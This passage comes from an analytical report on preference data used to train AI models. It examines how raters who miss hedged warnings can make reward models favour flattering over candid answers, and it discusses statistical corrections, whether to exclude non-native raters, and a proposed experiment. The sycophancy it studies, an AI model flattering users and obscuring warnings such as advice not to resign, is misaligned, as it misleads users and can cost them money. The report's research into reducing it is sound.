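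Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a consistency filter cannot catch a misreading that raters share. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", or always reads "perhaps a little optimistic" as mild approval, will pass every repeat test.

The filter could even make a misreading more common. Suppose 40% of raters always miss a hint, 40% miss it half the time and 20% never miss it. Together they miss it 60% of the time. If a filter removes the raters who miss it half the time, the rest will miss it 67% of the time. In the houseplant example, that would raise the share who choose the flattering answer from 48% to just over 50%, so the flattering answer would win.

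To find a misreading that raters share, a developer would have to ask them what they think the text or the question means, or check whether groups that agree on most items differ on one kind of item. Examiners call the second method differential item functioning. It can show that two groups respond differently to hedged criticism, but not which group has understood it.

Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural differences between raters explained little or none of their inconsistency, so a developer could not have screened out inconsistent raters by choosing particular groups.

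### Adding rater terms to the preference model

McNamara's advice to correct for stable differences suits examinations, where raters differ mainly in severity. Preference data is harder to correct. *PEBS* (2026) explains that the usual method combines everyone's choices and fits an average rater, who may not resemble any real one. Statisticians can add terms for individual raters, but only some of those terms affect a choice between two answers.

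Suppose a and b are the values of answers A and B apart from any flattery. The rater's severity is s, and w is the weight that the rater gives to flattery. For each answer, k is 1 if it contains flattery and 0 if it does not. Then:

log-odds of choosing A = (a + w × k_A − s) − (b + w × k_B − s) = a − b + w × (k_A − k_B)

Severity cancels out, but the flattery term remains whenever only one answer is flattering. In the houseplant example, a − b is 0.5, because the flattering answer is warmer. The weight w is −1.5 for a rater who notices the flattery and 0 for one who misses it.

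The table shows how different kinds of rater would judge that pair. The size of each difference is invented.

| Difference between raters | Log-odds of choosing the flattering answer | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None: the rater notices the flattery | −1.0 | 27% |
| Severity: gives every answer a lower score | −1.0 | 27% |
| Decisiveness: responds half as strongly to every quality | −0.5 | 38% |
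| Position: leans towards the answer shown first | −0.7 if it comes first, −1.3 if second | 33% or 21% |
| Missed cue: gives flattery no weight | +0.5 | 62% |

Existing methods mainly deal with differences that affect all of a rater's judgements. *PEBS* estimates an offset and a slope for each rater and pulls both towards the average across raters. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common model that gives each rater one number for how reliably they choose the better answer. That number is the same in every context, so it cannot represent someone who judges facts well but misses hints.

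These methods can still reduce noise. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applied one to mental health experts' choices between five possible answers to clinical questions. When the model included an offset and a slope for each expert, the answer that the question's author had intended always ranked in the top three, whereas it sometimes ranked lower with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The researchers used the offsets and slopes to fit the model but left them out of the final scores.

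Leaving out the terms for individual raters would not correct for a cue that most raters miss. If most raters give flattery too little weight, the final scores will too. A method that pulls each rater's weight for flattery towards the average could even move a careful rater's weight towards the common mistake.

A correction for missed cues therefore needs to let w depend on something the developer has measured:

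w = average weight + effect of English score + effect of country + the rater's own deviation

In the houseplant example, the group that misses 20% of cues behaves as if w were −1.16, and the group that misses 40% behaves as if it were −0.86. If the difference follows English scores within each country, the developer could give the second group's choices the first group's weight. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that choices between two answers cannot identify hidden types of rater, and using measured scores also avoids this problem.

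However, if the second group noticed the flattery but minded it less, the correction would replace their values with someone else's. A developer could also ask raters what each answer advises and estimate w from those who understood. A person or model would also have to mark which answers contain flattery, and could miss it too.

More elaborate models can predict how particular groups will rate a text. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, trained a network that uses the text, the rater's identity and demographic details. It did especially well on datasets where raters disagreed a lot, such as one on toxic comments, and had less of an advantage on politeness, where they agreed more. The network was designed to represent people's ratings rather than correct them, so if a group misreads a hint, a more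 accurate model of that group will reproduce the misreading more closely.

### Whether to exclude non-native raters

Excluding non-native raters would remove people who read English much as many users do, although it would be simpler than any of these methods. If 40% of B2 raters miss the candid answer's advice not to resign, a similar share of B2 users probably will too. The answer would then serve those users poorly, and a team of native speakers might never discover the problem.

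That does not make the B2 raters' preferences right. A user who misses the warning may still lose $60,000, even if they liked the flattering answer. But these raters can reliably report what they understood. A developer could ask them what each answer advises and use the results to favour answers that both groups understand, such as one that says "Do not resign yet." This would also make the warning clearer to native speakers, some of whom miss hints too.

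Excluding raters might also achieve little. If the 11% of NVIDIA's general raters outside the six mainly English-speaking countries missed 40% of cues and the rest missed 20%, removing the 11% would lower the share of choices for the flattering answer from 34.7% to 34.0%. If the programming raters, 64% of whom were outside those countries, differed in the same way, the share would fall from 38.5% to 34.0%, but tone matters less in their work. The calculation also uses location as a measure of English, and excluding raters on that basis would remove fluent raters in Delhi and keep weak readers in London.

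The case for excluding non-native raters is stronger when the task requires catching subtle faults and the developer has no time to test or train anyone. Even then, testing whether raters understand hints would be fairer and more accurate than selecting them by first language.

A similar dispute has arisen over the TOEFL. The PIE News, an education news site, reports that petitioners claim nearly all spoken answers are now scored in India. Anglim, a critic of the change who had helped train the new staff, liked working with them but worried about a team of only non-native speakers. ETS replied that new raters get the same training as existing ones. Xi and Mollaun's results support ETS on accuracy, but Anglim also objected to hiring from only one place. That objection would apply equally to an all-American team, whose members could also share misreadings.

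### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary raters' English and the wording of the answers separately. Researchers would recruit raters in several countries where some people grow up speaking English and others learn it later, such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines. All raters would take the same English test and have the same contractor, pay and instructions. The researchers would then compare stronger and weaker readers of English within each country, so that differences between countries could not explain the result.

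Each rater would choose between flattering and candid answers to many requests. The candid answer would only hint at its main warning in half the pairs and state it outright in the other half, with length and friendliness kept as similar as possible. Different raters would see different versions of each pair. The table uses the houseplant figures to show how often each group would choose the flattering answer under three explanations.

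| Explanation | Hinted warning, stronger English | Hinted warning, weaker English | Stated warning, stronger English | Stated warning, weaker English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker readers miss hints | 34% | 41% | 27% | 27% |
| Weaker readers mind flattery less | 34% | 41% | 34% | 41% |
| Weaker readers are only more severe | 34% | 34% | 27% | 27% |

After each choice, the rater would say what the candid answer advised, because asking earlier would reveal that there was something to find. Some raters would also judge a few pairs again a week later as a check on their consistency.

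The researchers would need about 750 independent judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 34% and 41% at the usual 5% significance level. One person's judgements are not fully independent, because some people like flattery more than others do. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation between one rater's judgements is 0.05, the number needed nearly doubles (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95), to about 1,460 judgements from 73 raters per group.

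Those numbers are only enough to detect the gap on hinted warnings. To show that the gap shrinks when the warning is stated, the researchers would need about 1,400 judgements of each kind of pair from each group, before allowing for correlation. If each rater judged 20 pairs of each kind, that would take between 65 and 135 raters per group, depending on how consistent a rater's liking for flattery is across the two kinds.

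Testing the pattern separately in three countries would therefore take at most about 810 raters, roughly half as many as PRISM recruited. Paying each of them for an hour at Anthropic's stated minimum of $16 would cost about $13,000.
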